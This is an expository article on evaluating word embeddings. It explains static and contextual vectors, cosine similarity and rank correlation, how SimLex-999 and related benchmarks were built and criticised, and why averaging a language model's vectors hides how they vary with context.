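# Intrinsic evaluation of contextualized word embeddings: why SimLex-999 and similar benchmarks miss how language-model vectors change with context

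## Word vectors, context and intrinsic evaluation

A word embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a word in a computer program. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so what a program learns about one word partly carries over to similar words. Until about 2018, most systems used the same vector for a word in every sentence. Language models such as ELMo and BERT instead compute a new vector each time a word occurs, based on the words around it. Intrinsic evaluation tests either kind of vector directly, usually by comparing it with people's judgments of meaning. The best-known tests, including SimLex-999, a list of English word pairs, were made when most systems used one vector per word. People judged the words in these tests without seeing them in a sentence, so the tests don't measure how the newer vectors change with context.

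### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

"Word" can mean an item in the dictionary, called a word type, or a particular use of that item in a text, called a word token. Smith (2019), in *Contextual Word Representations*, counts both in the sentence "A word token is a word observed in a piece of text." It has thirteen tokens, counting the full stop, but only eleven types, because "word" and lower-case "a" each appear twice. "Occurrence" is a safer name than "token" for a single use, since engineers also use "token" for the fragments of words that a language model reads.

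A static embedding is a lookup table with one vector for each word type. It relies on the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. One common variant of word2vec, software released in 2013, starts with random vectors and adjusts them as it works through a large body of text. *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", where training moves the vector for "apricot" a little closer to those of its neighbours, such as "jam", and a little further from those of randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix". Each word has two vectors during training, one as target and one as neighbour, and users often add them together at the end or keep only the target vector. GloVe, the other widely used static model, is trained on counts of how often words appear together across the whole collection of text.

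A static embedding has one vector per word, so "bug" has the same vector in "There is a bug in my soup" and "There is a bug in my code", a pair of sentences from *From Word Types to Tokens and Back* (Apidianaki, 2023). That vector combines the contexts in which the insect and the programming error appear. Combining meanings also affects the vectors of other words. "Rat" and "screen" have little to do with each other, but each resembles one meaning of "mouse". Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2018) point out in *From Word to Sense Embeddings* that a single vector for "mouse" therefore pulls the two words towards each other.

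A contextualized embedding is the vector a language model computes for one occurrence of a word, so "bug" gets one vector in the soup sentence and another in the code sentence. Most research in this area has used BERT, and this section follows its original English version as an example. A tokenizer first cuts the text into word pieces from a fixed list of 30,000. It keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones, as when "playing" becomes "play" and "ing". The model then looks up a starting vector of 768 numbers for each piece in a table and adds further numbers to mark the piece's position. At this point "bug" has the same vector in both sentences, because it is the same word and stands fourth in each.

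The difference arises in the twelve layers of this version of BERT. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes, for every piece, a set of weights over all the pieces in the input, and uses them to mix information from the other positions into that piece's vector. After the first layer, the vector for "bug" already contains some information from "soup" or "code". Each later layer repeats the operation on the output of the one before. Every occurrence of a piece therefore gets twelve vectors, one from each layer, or thirteen counting the starting vector. The training procedure picks 15% of the pieces in a text, hides most of them, and adjusts BERT's weights until the model gets better at recovering the originals from the words on both sides.

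ELMo, slightly older, reached a similar result with two recurrent networks, one reading from the left and one from the right. Most current chatbots use a third design, the causal or left-to-right model, in which attention reaches only backwards. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, note that causal models also produce contextual embeddings, though those from BERT-like models seem to work particularly well as representations. Causal embeddings need care partly because they miss later context. In the two bug sentences, the words before "bug" are identical and the word that settles its meaning comes afterwards, so a left-to-right model gives both occurrences exactly the same vector in every layer.

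With so many vectors available, a researcher who wants a single vector for a word has to choose. Jurafsky and Martin describe two common choices, the final layer and the average of the last four. If the tokenizer has split the word, the researcher also has to reduce the vectors of its pieces to one. Averaging them is usual, but Apidianaki lists other methods, such as taking the largest or smallest value in each position, or keeping only the last piece. The readout consists of the choice of layer, the pooling of pieces, any rescaling of the numbers, and the measure of similarity. Two researchers using the same model and sentences can get different scores because their readouts differ.

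### Cosine, correlation and agreement

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors' first numbers together, then their second numbers, and so on, and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, if u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling u to (6, 8) leaves the cosine with v unchanged, because the cosine depends only on direction. The vector (−4, 3) is at a right angle to u, so their cosine is 0. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

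Dividing the dot product by the vectors' lengths keeps frequent words from looking similar to everything. In vectors made of raw counts, these words have large numbers simply because they occur often, and large numbers inflate the plain dot product. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using Wikipedia counts for only three neighbouring words, "pie", "data" and "computer". "Information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

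Cosines between a language model's vectors are harder to interpret this way. The vectors tend to point in a narrow range of directions (anisotropy), so two unrelated words can have a cosine close to 1, and a value of 0.8 means little by itself. Partly for this reason, evaluations rarely rely on individual cosines. They use a correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1, to measure how closely cosines rise and fall with human ratings over many items.

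Pearson's coefficient measures how nearly the two sets of numbers fall on a straight line. For ratings x and cosines y with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks instead of the original values, so it measures order and ignores spacing. Suppose people rate four pairs of sentences containing "bug" from 0 (unrelated meanings) to 4 (same meaning), and their average ratings are 0, 1, 3 and 4. A model's cosines for the same pairs are 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.95. The order is the same, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. Pearson's is about 0.77, because the model's first three values are close together while the human ratings are spread out. Swapping the model's middle two values lowers Spearman's coefficient to 0.8 and Pearson's to about 0.74.

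Neither coefficient changes if every cosine goes up by the same amount. A model could therefore place all uses of a word much too close together by human standards and still correlate well. Detecting this error requires looking at the cosines themselves, for instance by comparing the model's average cosine for unrelated meanings with its average for identical ones.

Human ratings are noisy too. Inter-annotator agreement is how closely different people's ratings of the same items match. A common way to compute it is to correlate each annotator's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then average the correlations. Trott and Bergen (2021) used this method for *RAW-C*, a dataset of ambiguous words in short sentences. Armendariz, Purver and colleagues (2019) note in *CoSimLex* that researchers treat inter-annotator agreement as an upper bound on what a model can reach, but this is more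 a convention than a mathematical limit. One person's ratings contain slips and idiosyncrasies that largely cancel out in an average, so a model that follows the average closely can score higher than a typical annotator. Low agreement is still a warning about the test, because it may mean that the instructions were unclear, the annotators were careless, or the items have no settled answer.

### Testing the vectors or testing an application

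Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar define intrinsic evaluation as testing the quality and coherence of a vector space independently of how it performs in applications. Extrinsic evaluation measures how well the vectors work in a task such as translation, question answering or sentiment analysis.

An extrinsic score measures how well vectors work in an application, which is what most people want them for, but it does not isolate the vectors' contribution. For example, to build a program on BERT that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, engineers put a small classifier on top of the model and train it on labelled reviews. This training usually adjusts some of BERT's own weights too. The final accuracy depends on the vectors, the classifier, the labelled data and the training settings, so any of these may be responsible for an improvement. If training has changed BERT's weights, the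 finished program also uses different vectors from those the original model produced. ELMo raises a similar difficulty, because when engineers build it into an application, the system learns how much weight to give each layer for that task.

The task may also depend very little on the property being evaluated. A review classifier can do well using words like "delightful" and "dreary", so its accuracy would hardly suffer if the model gave "bug" the same vector for an insect and a software error. Apidianaki sets extrinsic tests aside for this kind of reason, arguing that the complexity of applications can obscure the aspects that matter for judging an embedding.

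Intrinsic scores cannot replace extrinsic ones. Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar cite several studies in which intrinsic results did not track performance in applications, and they consider both kinds of test necessary. An intrinsic test measures whether a model's vectors place the uses of a word roughly where people would place them, but the score depends on the readout as well as the model.

### What context does to a word

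Testing whether vectors change properly with context requires an account of how meanings change. The linguist Alan Cruse offered one in 1986, as a compromise between linguists who held that words have separate senses and those who thought this separateness was an illusion. Armendariz and colleagues used his account as a starting point for their dataset.

Cruse's first process is sense selection, in which context determines which of a word's distinct meanings applies. In "We finally reached the bank", the bank could be a financial institution or the side of a river, and readers notice the ambiguity because the sentence does not quite work until they settle on one meaning. In "At this point, the bank was covered with brambles", the brambles indicate a riverbank.

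In the second process, contextual modulation, context emphasizes some traits of a single meaning and plays down others. In "Sue is visiting her pregnant cousin", the cousin is evidently a woman. "Peter doesn't like his cousin" leaves the sex open, but readers don't feel that anything is missing. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity* describes "cousin" as indeterminate with respect to gender, just as "kick" doesn't specify which foot was used, and neither word needs a second sense to account for this. In "Arthur poured the butter into a dish", the verb implies that the butter is liquid, and probably warm too. Modulation is a matter of degree and has no fixed set of outcomes, so on this view a word means something slightly different in every context.

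Cruse argued for keeping the two processes apart. English speakers can contrast bitches with dogs because "dog" has an established sense that covers only males, but they cannot comfortably say that Mary likes mares better than horses. If context could freely narrow any general word, "horse" should narrow to "stallion" in that sentence, just as "dog" narrows to the male animal. It does not, which suggests that an established sense follows its own rules, even if it began as a frequent modulation.

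Both processes should affect judgments of similarity. "Bank" should seem closer to "building society" in a sentence about loans than in one about a river. Similarly, Armendariz and colleagues expect "butter" to seem closer to "vegetable oil" when the context describes it as hot and liquid in a frying pan than when the context stresses its dairy origin.

The distinction between homonymy and polysemy is separate from the one between sense selection and modulation. Homonyms share a form but have unrelated meanings, like the bark of a tree and the bark of a dog. A polysemous word has distinct but related meanings, like "chicken" for the animal and for its meat. Trott and Bergen cite estimates that about 7% of English word forms are homonymous and as many as 84% are polysemous. Both homonymy and polysemy require sense selection because there are separate meanings to choose from. Modulation applies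 within each of those meanings, and also to words that have only one meaning.

These boundaries are less firm than the terms suggest. One test for polysemy is shared origin and another is whether the meanings seem related. The two can conflict because meanings with a common origin sometimes change until they no longer seem related. Senses are also hard to count. WordNet, a large lexical database, lists more than thirty for "get", and Smith observes that people could argue over whether "bank" in "blood bank" has the financial sense or a separate one. Cruse disliked the labels "homonymy" and "polysemy" because they imply that the basic unit is the word form and its senses are mere variants. He treated one form with one sense as the basic unit. Authors also use the terms differently. Jurafsky and Martin apply "polysemy" to any word with several senses, related or not.

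Trott and Bergen derive two requirements for an evaluation from this background. The first, disambiguation, is to test whether a model separates a word's distinct meanings. The second, contextual gradation, is to test whether it adjusts shades within a single meaning by degrees, as people do. In their example of gradation, a boy and a cheetah both "run" in the same sense of the word, but a reader probably pictures the two scenes differently and might well judge the cheetah's running to be more like a jaguar's than a toddler's.

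A test can meet one demand but not the other. In word sense disambiguation, a long-established task, a program assigns each occurrence of a word to one of the senses in a fixed list. A program that always found the right sense and then returned a single stored vector for it would score perfectly on that task, but it would treat the boy, the cheetah and the toddler exactly alike.

A static embedding fails on both counts. It gives "bug" the same vector in any two sentences, so the cosine between them is always 1. Over a set of such same-word pairs, the cosines do not vary, so the denominator of the correlation coefficient is zero and the correlation is undefined. Out-of-context benchmarks avoid this problem because each item consists of two different words, and a static embedding has a different vector for each.

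## How SimLex-999 and similar benchmarks were built

SimLex-999 is a list of 999 English word pairs, each with an average human rating of how similar the two words are in meaning. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (*SimLex-999*, 2014) built it to correct a fault in earlier lists, which gave high ratings to words that merely go together. In their terms, "cup" and "coffee" are associated because people drink coffee from cups, but they aren't similar, since one is a container and the other a drink. "Cup" and "mug" are similar because the objects have much the same shape and use.

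The distinction matters for word vectors because models learn them from the contexts in which words occur. "Coffee" and "cup" often occur together, so their vectors may end up close even though coffee and cups have little in common. This error does not show up on a benchmark that gives the pair a high rating.

### Choosing the pairs

Hill and colleagues started from the University of South Florida's free-association database. Its compilers had given people one of about 5,000 cue words and asked for the first related word that came to mind, which produced some 72,000 pairs. The words in each pair were all associated to some degree, but their similarity ranged from near-synonyms such as "deodorant" and "antiperspirant" to opposites such as "good" and "evil". The team took 900 of these pairs and made the other 99 by pairing words from the 900 at random, discarding any combination already in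 the database.

Each pair in SimLex-999 contains two words of the same part of speech, with 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. The team kept only words that occur as a single part of speech at least 75% of the time in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. They wanted more consistent ratings, but the filter also removed some ambiguous words before anyone had rated them. They also balanced the list between concrete and abstract words, because some earlier lists consisted mostly of concrete ones.

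### Collecting the ratings

The raters were 500 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The team explained similarity to them with examples rather than a definition. "Cup" and "mug" were synonyms, "alligator" and "crocodile" were nearly synonyms, and "car" and "crash" were related but not similar. The team told raters who were unsure to consider how close the two words were to being synonyms. Before starting, raters had to pick the most similar of three associated pairs, for instance choosing "bread" and "toast" over "bread" and "butter".

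Each person rated 119 pairs in whole numbers from 0 to 6, using sliders on screens of six or seven pairs. The last pair on each screen appeared again as the first on the next, which helped people use the scale consistently. Everyone rated the same 20 pairs among their 119. The team used these shared pairs to find 32 people whose average rating was more than one point above or below the norm, and moved their ratings one point towards it.

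The team then dropped 99 raters. Some had ratings that correlated unusually poorly with everyone else's, some were among the 10% of raters whose removal raised agreement most, and six had failed a check question. At least 36 raters remained for every pair. Removing people because they disagree with others raises agreement among the rest, so the agreement figures for the filtered ratings are somewhat inflated.

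For SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation of 0.67 between pairs of raters, compared with 0.61 for WordSim-353, then the most popular benchmark. The SimLex-999 figure rises to 0.78 when each rater is compared with the average of the others. Raters agreed most on adjectives, possibly because many of the adjective pairs lie on a single scale, such as temperature.

To check that the instructions worked, the SimLex-999 team had 100 new people use them to rate the WordSim-353 pairs. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07 out of 10. Earlier researchers had sorted the WordSim-353 pairs into similar and merely associated ones. The new ratings correlated with the old at 0.73 for the similar pairs but only 0.38 for the associated ones. People can evidently distinguish similarity from association when asked to, and their ratings depend heavily on the instructions.

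### Scoring a model

To score a static embedding, a researcher looks up the two vectors for each word pair, computes their cosine, and calculates Spearman's correlation between the 999 cosines and the 999 human ratings. The five ratings below come from a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face. The SimLex-999 team rescaled the original ratings to run from 0 to 10, to match other benchmarks. The cosines are invented for illustration.

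| Pair | Human rating | Human rank | Invented cosine | Model rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy – cheerful | 9.55 | 1 | 0.64 | 3 | 4 |
| smart – intelligent | 9.20 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| fast – rapid | 8.75 | 3 | 0.60 | 4 | 1 |
| old – new | 1.58 | 4 | 0.70 | 2 | 4 |
| hard – easy | 0.95 | 5 | 0.55 | 5 | 0 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient for n pairs is

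ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Most of the loss comes from "old" and "new", which the imaginary model places second. This is a typical mistake for a static embedding, because opposites occur in similar contexts. If the model gave this pair a cosine of 0.57, it would drop to fourth place and ρ would rise to 0.9.

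The models that Hill and colleagues tested scored between 0.098 and 0.414. In a closer comparison of neural models, every model did worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs than on the whole list, as one would expect if the models were measuring association instead of similarity. Later systems did much better, and one that combined several embeddings with two lexical databases reached 0.76. That is higher than the agreement between two raters and just below the agreement between one rater and the average of the rest.

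### RG-65, WordSim-353, MEN and Multi-SimLex

Word-similarity tests go back to 1965, when Rubenstein and Goodenough collected ratings for 65 word pairs, now called RG-65. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, explain that the purpose was to test the linguistic hypothesis that a word's contexts are evidence of its meaning. RG-65 measures similarity, but its dissimilar pairs are also unassociated, so a model that captures only association can still score well.

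Raters for WordSim-353 scored word pairs for "similarity", but their instructions described the top of the scale as "VERY closely related" and told them to treat opposites as similar. "Coast" and "shore" score about 9 out of 10 in both WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, but "clothes" and "closet", which are associated but not similar, score 8.00 in WordSim-353 and 1.96 in SimLex-999.

MEN, with 3,000 word pairs, explicitly measures relatedness. People saw two pairs at a time and chose the more related one. Each pair appeared in 50 comparisons, and its score is the number of times people chose it. The words came from a collection of images, so most are concrete.

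*Multi-SimLex* (Vulić, Baker and colleagues, 2020) extended the SimLex-999 approach to 1,888 pairs in each of twelve languages. The English part has new ratings for all the original pairs and adds adverbs and less common words. Every rater scored the whole list over two or three weeks and could use a dictionary. Raters could then reconsider any score that differed from the others' average by 1.5 points or more.

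| Benchmark | Pairs | What people judged | Judgments per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-65 | 65 | Similarity of meaning | 15 | 0.85 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | Mostly relatedness | At least 13 | 0.61 |
| MEN | 3,000 | Relatedness | 50 comparisons | 0.68 (two of its creators) |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | Similarity | At least 36 | 0.67 |
| Multi-SimLex, English | 1,888 | Similarity | 13 | 0.70 |

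The agreement figures are only roughly comparable, because the teams collected and calculated them in different ways.

### Why the pairs have no sentences

None of these benchmarks shows the words in a sentence. Hill and colleagues considered doing so and gave four reasons against it. One was that someone would have to decide subjectively which senses a word has and which sentences represent them. Senses are hard to count, but a test in context does not need a list of them. For CoSimLex, for instance, people rated the same pair of words in different passages. Without a sentence, each rater still has to make a subjective choice of sense, and an average rating may combine several different choices.

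Cost was a better reason to collect ratings without context sentences. With two sentences for each word, every pair would have four combinations, so 999 pairs would become almost 4,000 items, each needing dozens of ratings. Most models at the time had one vector per word and could not have used the sentences anyway. Omitting them was sensible for a benchmark published in 2014, but that doesn't show whether the ratings suit a model whose vectors change with context.

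The team also grouped the pairs by part of speech, and argued that this could clarify the meaning of words that can be, for example, either nouns or verbs. Grouping does clarify these words, though the 75% filter had already removed many of them. It doesn't help with "mouse", which is a noun whether it means the animal or the computer device.

Hill and colleagues also argued that truly polysemous words are infrequent, and that when one does occur, the other word in the pair can show which meaning applies. The claim about frequency depends on a narrow definition of polysemy. They specify "etymologically" polysemous words, which seems to mean words whose senses have separate origins, called homonyms here. Homonyms are uncommon, but by the estimates Trott and Bergen cite, most English word forms have several related meanings.

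Hill and colleagues are right that the other word in a pair can show raters which sense is meant, but they don't conclude that the ratings therefore depend on context, even though SimLex-999 contains no sentences. If "money" tells a rater which kind of bank to think of, the rater is judging "bank" in a one-word context. The rater compares money with a financial institution, while a static embedding's similarity score uses a single vector for "bank" that blends all its uses, including the riverside ones.

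The Multi-SimLex translators relied on the same kind of context. Mandarin has no general word for "brother", only words for an older and a younger one, so the translators had to choose whichever better fitted the relation between the two English words in the pair. They could choose arbitrarily only if neither fitted better.

Opposites may be another case. They make up only about a tenth of the verb pairs in SimLex-999, yet removing them raises the correlation with ConceptNet embeddings, a set of static vectors that draws partly on expert knowledge, from 0.533 to 0.706. One explanation is that seeing two opposites together draws attention to the feature on which they differ. "Hot" and "cold" are alike in nearly every respect, but the pair makes people think of temperature, on which the two words are far apart. When people rate words one feature at a time, they find opposites almost as similar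 as synonyms. A simpler explanation is that raters followed the instructions and judged how close the words were to being synonyms, which would give "hot" and "cold" a low score whatever the raters noticed about temperature.

Verbs with several senses provide further evidence, also with complications. On SimVerb-3500, a benchmark of verb pairs, vectors from ERNIE, a language model similar to BERT, match human ratings better when they are averaged over sentences containing the word than when the word is fed in alone. With opposites removed, using ordinary Wikipedia sentences raises the correlation by 0.05, and using example sentences from a dictionary raises it by 0.12. Computing a separate vector for each sense, and comparing only the two senses that match best, raises it by 0.13, with the largest gain for pairs of verbs that have many senses. This fits the idea that people choose the senses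 that bring two words closest together, but the gain is only 0.01 larger than the gain from averaging over all the dictionary sentences. Feeding ERNIE both words of an antonym pair at once, which is closest to what a rater sees, produced nothing useful. The best evidence that each word acts as context for the other is still the rating procedure, in which every rater saw the two words side by side.

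### Criticisms from the era of static vectors

Researchers were criticizing word-similarity tests long before contextualized embeddings appeared. *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (2018) traces the criticism back to at least 1999. Much of it appeared in 2016 at RepEval, a workshop on evaluating word vectors. The introduction to its *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Evaluating Vector-Space Representations for NLP* (2016) reports 23 intrinsic benchmarks "by some counts", most of them based on ratings of word pairs.

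A basic complaint is that similarity has no single meaning. In *A critique of word similarity*, Batchkarov, Kober and colleagues (2016) point out that "chicken" and "rice" score 0.14 in SimLex-999 and 0.68 in MEN, with both scales converted to run from 0 to 1. The two benchmarks set out to measure different relations, which makes the example less damaging than it looks. Batchkarov and colleagues also argue more broadly that each application needs its own kind of similarity. A program that sorts theatre reviews into favourable and unfavourable should treat "good acting" and "cluttered set" as opposites, but one that searches for news about the theatre should treat them as near-equivalents. SimLex-999 defines its relation more clearly than WordSim-353 does, but a given application may need a different one. *Just Rank* (2022) still lists the vagueness of "similarity" first among its concerns.

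WordSim-353 rates "bank" and "money" at 8.5 out of 10, as if "bank" had only its financial sense. Faruqui and colleagues object that ignoring polysemy in this way can unfairly penalize a vector that captures a different sense. The objection applies to any benchmark that gives each word pair a single correct score.

Similarity scores are also only weakly linked to performance in applications. Faruqui and colleagues cite two studies that found no strong correlation between these scores and performance in tasks such as parsing and sentiment analysis. At the same workshop, Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo tested the link in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*. They trained nine versions of word2vec that differed only in the context window, the number of words on each side that count as neighbours. They ranked the versions on eight word-pair benchmarks and on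 three tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding phrases and finding names. Six of the benchmarks correlated negatively with every task, so choosing a version at random would have been better than choosing by benchmark score.

SimLex-999 was the exception, with correlations between 0.85 and 1.00. Chiu and colleagues suggest that wide windows capture a word's topic while narrow ones capture its grammatical role, which matters more in these tasks. Benchmarks that reward association favour wide windows. The result supports SimLex-999, which Korhonen also co-authored, but it rests on only nine versions of one model and three closely related tasks. The other benchmarks might be better predictors for a task that depends on topic, such as sorting news articles by subject.

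Researchers also tended to report small improvements without testing whether they were statistically significant. Batchkarov and colleagues showed how much a score can depend on the choice of word pairs by drawing 500 random samples from each benchmark, allowing repeats, and scoring the same word2vec vectors on each sample. The scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.39 on SimLex-999, from 0.64 to 0.70 on MEN, and from 0.29 to 0.95 on a set of only 30 pairs. By comparison, a newly published model's scores differed from word2vec's by less than 0.02 on three of the benchmarks.

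These ranges probably overstate the uncertainty in comparing two models, because a sample that is easy for one is likely to be easy for the other. Steiger's test, which Faruqui and colleagues describe, accounts for this by considering how closely the two models' rankings agree. Batchkarov and colleagues also proposed a check in which a benchmark fails if its scores ever rise as random noise is added to the vectors. RG-65 failed this check, but Le (2017), in *A Critique of a Critique of Word Similarity Datasets*, repeated it on synthetic data of the same size and found that, with enough repetitions, the data sometimes passed. He concluded that the check seems to measure only a benchmark's size.

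Most of these benchmarks have no separate data for tuning a model, so researchers who choose settings by benchmark score are tuning the model to the test itself, as Faruqui and colleagues warn. Hill and colleagues did this in a small way when they introduced SimLex-999. They tried word2vec vectors of five lengths and used the length that scored best on WordSim-353 and SimLex-999.

### What the benchmarks are still good for

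The critics disagreed about what to do next. Faruqui and colleagues recommended comparing vectors on applications until a better intrinsic test appeared. Batchkarov and colleagues also wanted to give applications more weight, but saw word similarity as a quick, approximate check early in model development. *Just Rank* proposes a new intrinsic test that looks only at highly similar pairs.

A quick check is useful when the models differ in one known respect and the score gap is large enough to be reliable. SimLex-999 can also help show what kind of relation a set of vectors captures. Hill and colleagues used it to compare word2vec vectors trained on ordinary text with vectors trained on grammatical relations between words. The grammatical vectors scored higher, with a comparatively large gain on the most strongly associated pairs, which suggests they were better at telling similarity from association.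 Multi-SimLex makes such comparisons possible across languages.

Researchers have used the same lists to score contextual models, often by feeding in each word on its own. A person rating "bank" and "money" sees both words, but a model tested this way processes each word without the other.

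## What is lost when a contextual model is scored on isolated words

Scoring a model on SimLex-999 requires one vector for each of the 1,028 words in the list. A static embedding already has these vectors, but with a language model the researcher has to combine a word's many vectors into one or find an input that yields only one. Ferret (2021), in *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models*, calls building word-level vectors from occurrences "neither a straightforward nor a neutral operation". The choice of method can change a score a great deal and limits what the score can show.

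### From many vectors to one

The simplest method is to give the model the word "bank" alone, as if it were a complete text, and keep the resulting vector. This assumes that the vector reflects the word's general meaning. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, object that the input is unnatural, because the word probably never appeared by itself in the training data. BERT also adds a special marker at each end of a text, and attention mixes these markers into the word's vector, so even this vector depends on more than the word.

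Some researchers therefore supply a little context, the same for every word. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes "semantically bleached" sentences, such as "This is" followed by the word, in which nearly all the meaning comes from the word itself. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) likewise obtains BERT vectors by putting every word into one fixed prompt. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives language models pairs of WordNet descriptions and words as examples before they produce vectors for SimLex-999. A fixed sentence works best if it affects all words in much the same way. "This is" probably doesn't, since it suits nouns better than verbs.

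Another option is to use the starting vector from the model's own table, which is a fully static embedding. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) examines how much meaning these vectors hold in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, by clustering them and inspecting the clusters by hand.

Averaging is the most common method. The researcher collects sentences that contain "bank", runs the model on each, and averages the vectors it computes for "bank". The model receives natural sentences, but the average depends on which sentences are sampled. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) used English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, where "bank" presumably rarely means a riverside. Averaging also assumes that the average vector can represent the word, even if none of the word's actual uses has a vector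 close to it.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) represented each word by the first principal component of its occurrence vectors, the direction along which they vary most. This method works best when that direction accounts for most of the variation, but Ethayarajh found that it explains less than 5% of the variance on average, after correcting for anisotropy.

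### Why an averaged score is blind to context

Suppose a sample contains n occurrences of a word, with vectors v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. Their mean is

m = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Each occurrence vector is then the mean plus a displacement due to its context:

vᵢ = m + dᵢ

The displacements sum to zero, because the n vectors add up to nm and subtracting m from each removes nm. Since m is the same for every sentence, the difference between the word's vectors in any two sentences equals the difference between their displacements.

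When a researcher scores averaged vectors on SimLex-999, the cosine for each pair is cos(m₁, m₂), which depends only on the two words' mean vectors. Replacing each word's displacements from its mean with any others that sum to zero therefore leaves every cosine, and so the score, unchanged.

For example, a model might give "bank" the two-dimensional vector (1, 0) in sentences about money and (0, 1) in sentences about rivers, and "lender" the vector (1, 0) everywhere. With equal numbers of money and river sentences, the mean for "bank" is (0.5, 0.5), and the displacements from it are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The dot product of the mean with "lender" is 0.5, and their lengths are 0.71 and 1, so their cosine is 0.5/0.71, or about 0.71.

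Setting the displacements to zero makes the model static, with the vector (0.5, 0.5) for "bank" in every sentence. Reversing their signs swaps the two meanings, so that "bank" resembles "lender" only in sentences about rivers.

| Model | "Bank" in money sentences | "Bank" in river sentences | Cosine of averaged "bank" with "lender" | Cosine in money sentences | Cosine in river sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
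| Contextual | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Static | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Swapped | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns show the differences clearly, but an out-of-context benchmark uses only the column before them.

The argument doesn't depend on having equal numbers of money and river sentences. If 80% of the sentences are about money, the mean is (0.8, 0.2) and its cosine with "lender" rises to 0.97. If 80% are about rivers, the cosine falls to 0.24, although the model has not changed. In either case, a static model whose vector for "bank" equals the mean gets the same result. So does a model that computes the right vectors for "bank" but assigns them to the wrong sentences, because reordering the vectors does not change their average.

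Averaging the cosines instead of the vectors helps only a little. Comparing "lender" with each occurrence of "bank" and averaging the cosines gives 0.5 for the contextual model, 0.71 for the static one and 0.5 for the swapped one. This distinguishes the static model from the other two, but the contextual model still gets the same score as the swapped one, even though it gets every meaning right and the swapped one gets every meaning wrong.

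The first principal component is a separate case because the displacements help determine its direction, so changing their size or direction can change the score. Shuffling them among the sentences does not change the score, since the component depends only on the collection of vectors, not on which sentence each came from.

The algebra does not cover a word fed in alone, because that word's vector comes from a single occurrence in an unusual context, not from an average over its occurrences in sentences. Changing how a model handles sentences may or may not change this vector. This leaves a weaker conclusion, that a high score on SimLex-999 can't show that the model uses context at all, let alone correctly. If someone saved the model's 1,028 lone-word vectors in a table and discarded the model, the table would get exactly the same score.

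Means and displacements may still be related in real models, because the same weights produce both. Models with good averages may therefore also tend to handle context well, but showing this would require a test in which the context varies.

### What averaging achieved with BERT

Averaged vectors can nevertheless do well on out-of-context benchmarks. Bommasani and colleagues tested nine sets of weights from five kinds of language model on RG-65, SimLex-999, SimVerb-3500 and a version of WordSim-353. Averaging a word's vectors across sentences clearly outperformed feeding in the word alone, and it also did better than taking the largest or smallest value in each position of the vectors.

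Two sizes of BERT scored higher on SimLex-999 with more sentences. The benchmarks together contain 2,005 different words, so 10,000 sentences works out to about five per word.

| Sentences in total | Roughly per word | 12-layer BERT | Best layer | 24-layer BERT | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.457 | 1 | – | – |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.501 | 3 | 0.504 | 1 |
| 500,000 | 250 | 0.512 | 3 | 0.512 | 6 |
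| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.513 | 3 | 0.524 | 15 |

For comparison, word2vec scored 0.442 and GloVe 0.371. Bommasani and colleagues admit that choosing the best layer for each benchmark favours BERT. With one layer fixed for all four benchmarks, 24-layer BERT still beat both static models on all of them. 12-layer BERT, fixed at layer 1, fell just short of word2vec on verbs.

The best-scoring layer tends to be a later one when more sentences are sampled. Bommasani and colleagues explain that a word's vectors vary more from sentence to sentence in later layers, and that averaging reduces this variation. In the notation above, the displacements in a small sample don't quite cancel out around the word's long-run mean, and larger displacements take more sentences to cancel. On this account, extra sentences raise the score by removing more of the effect of context.

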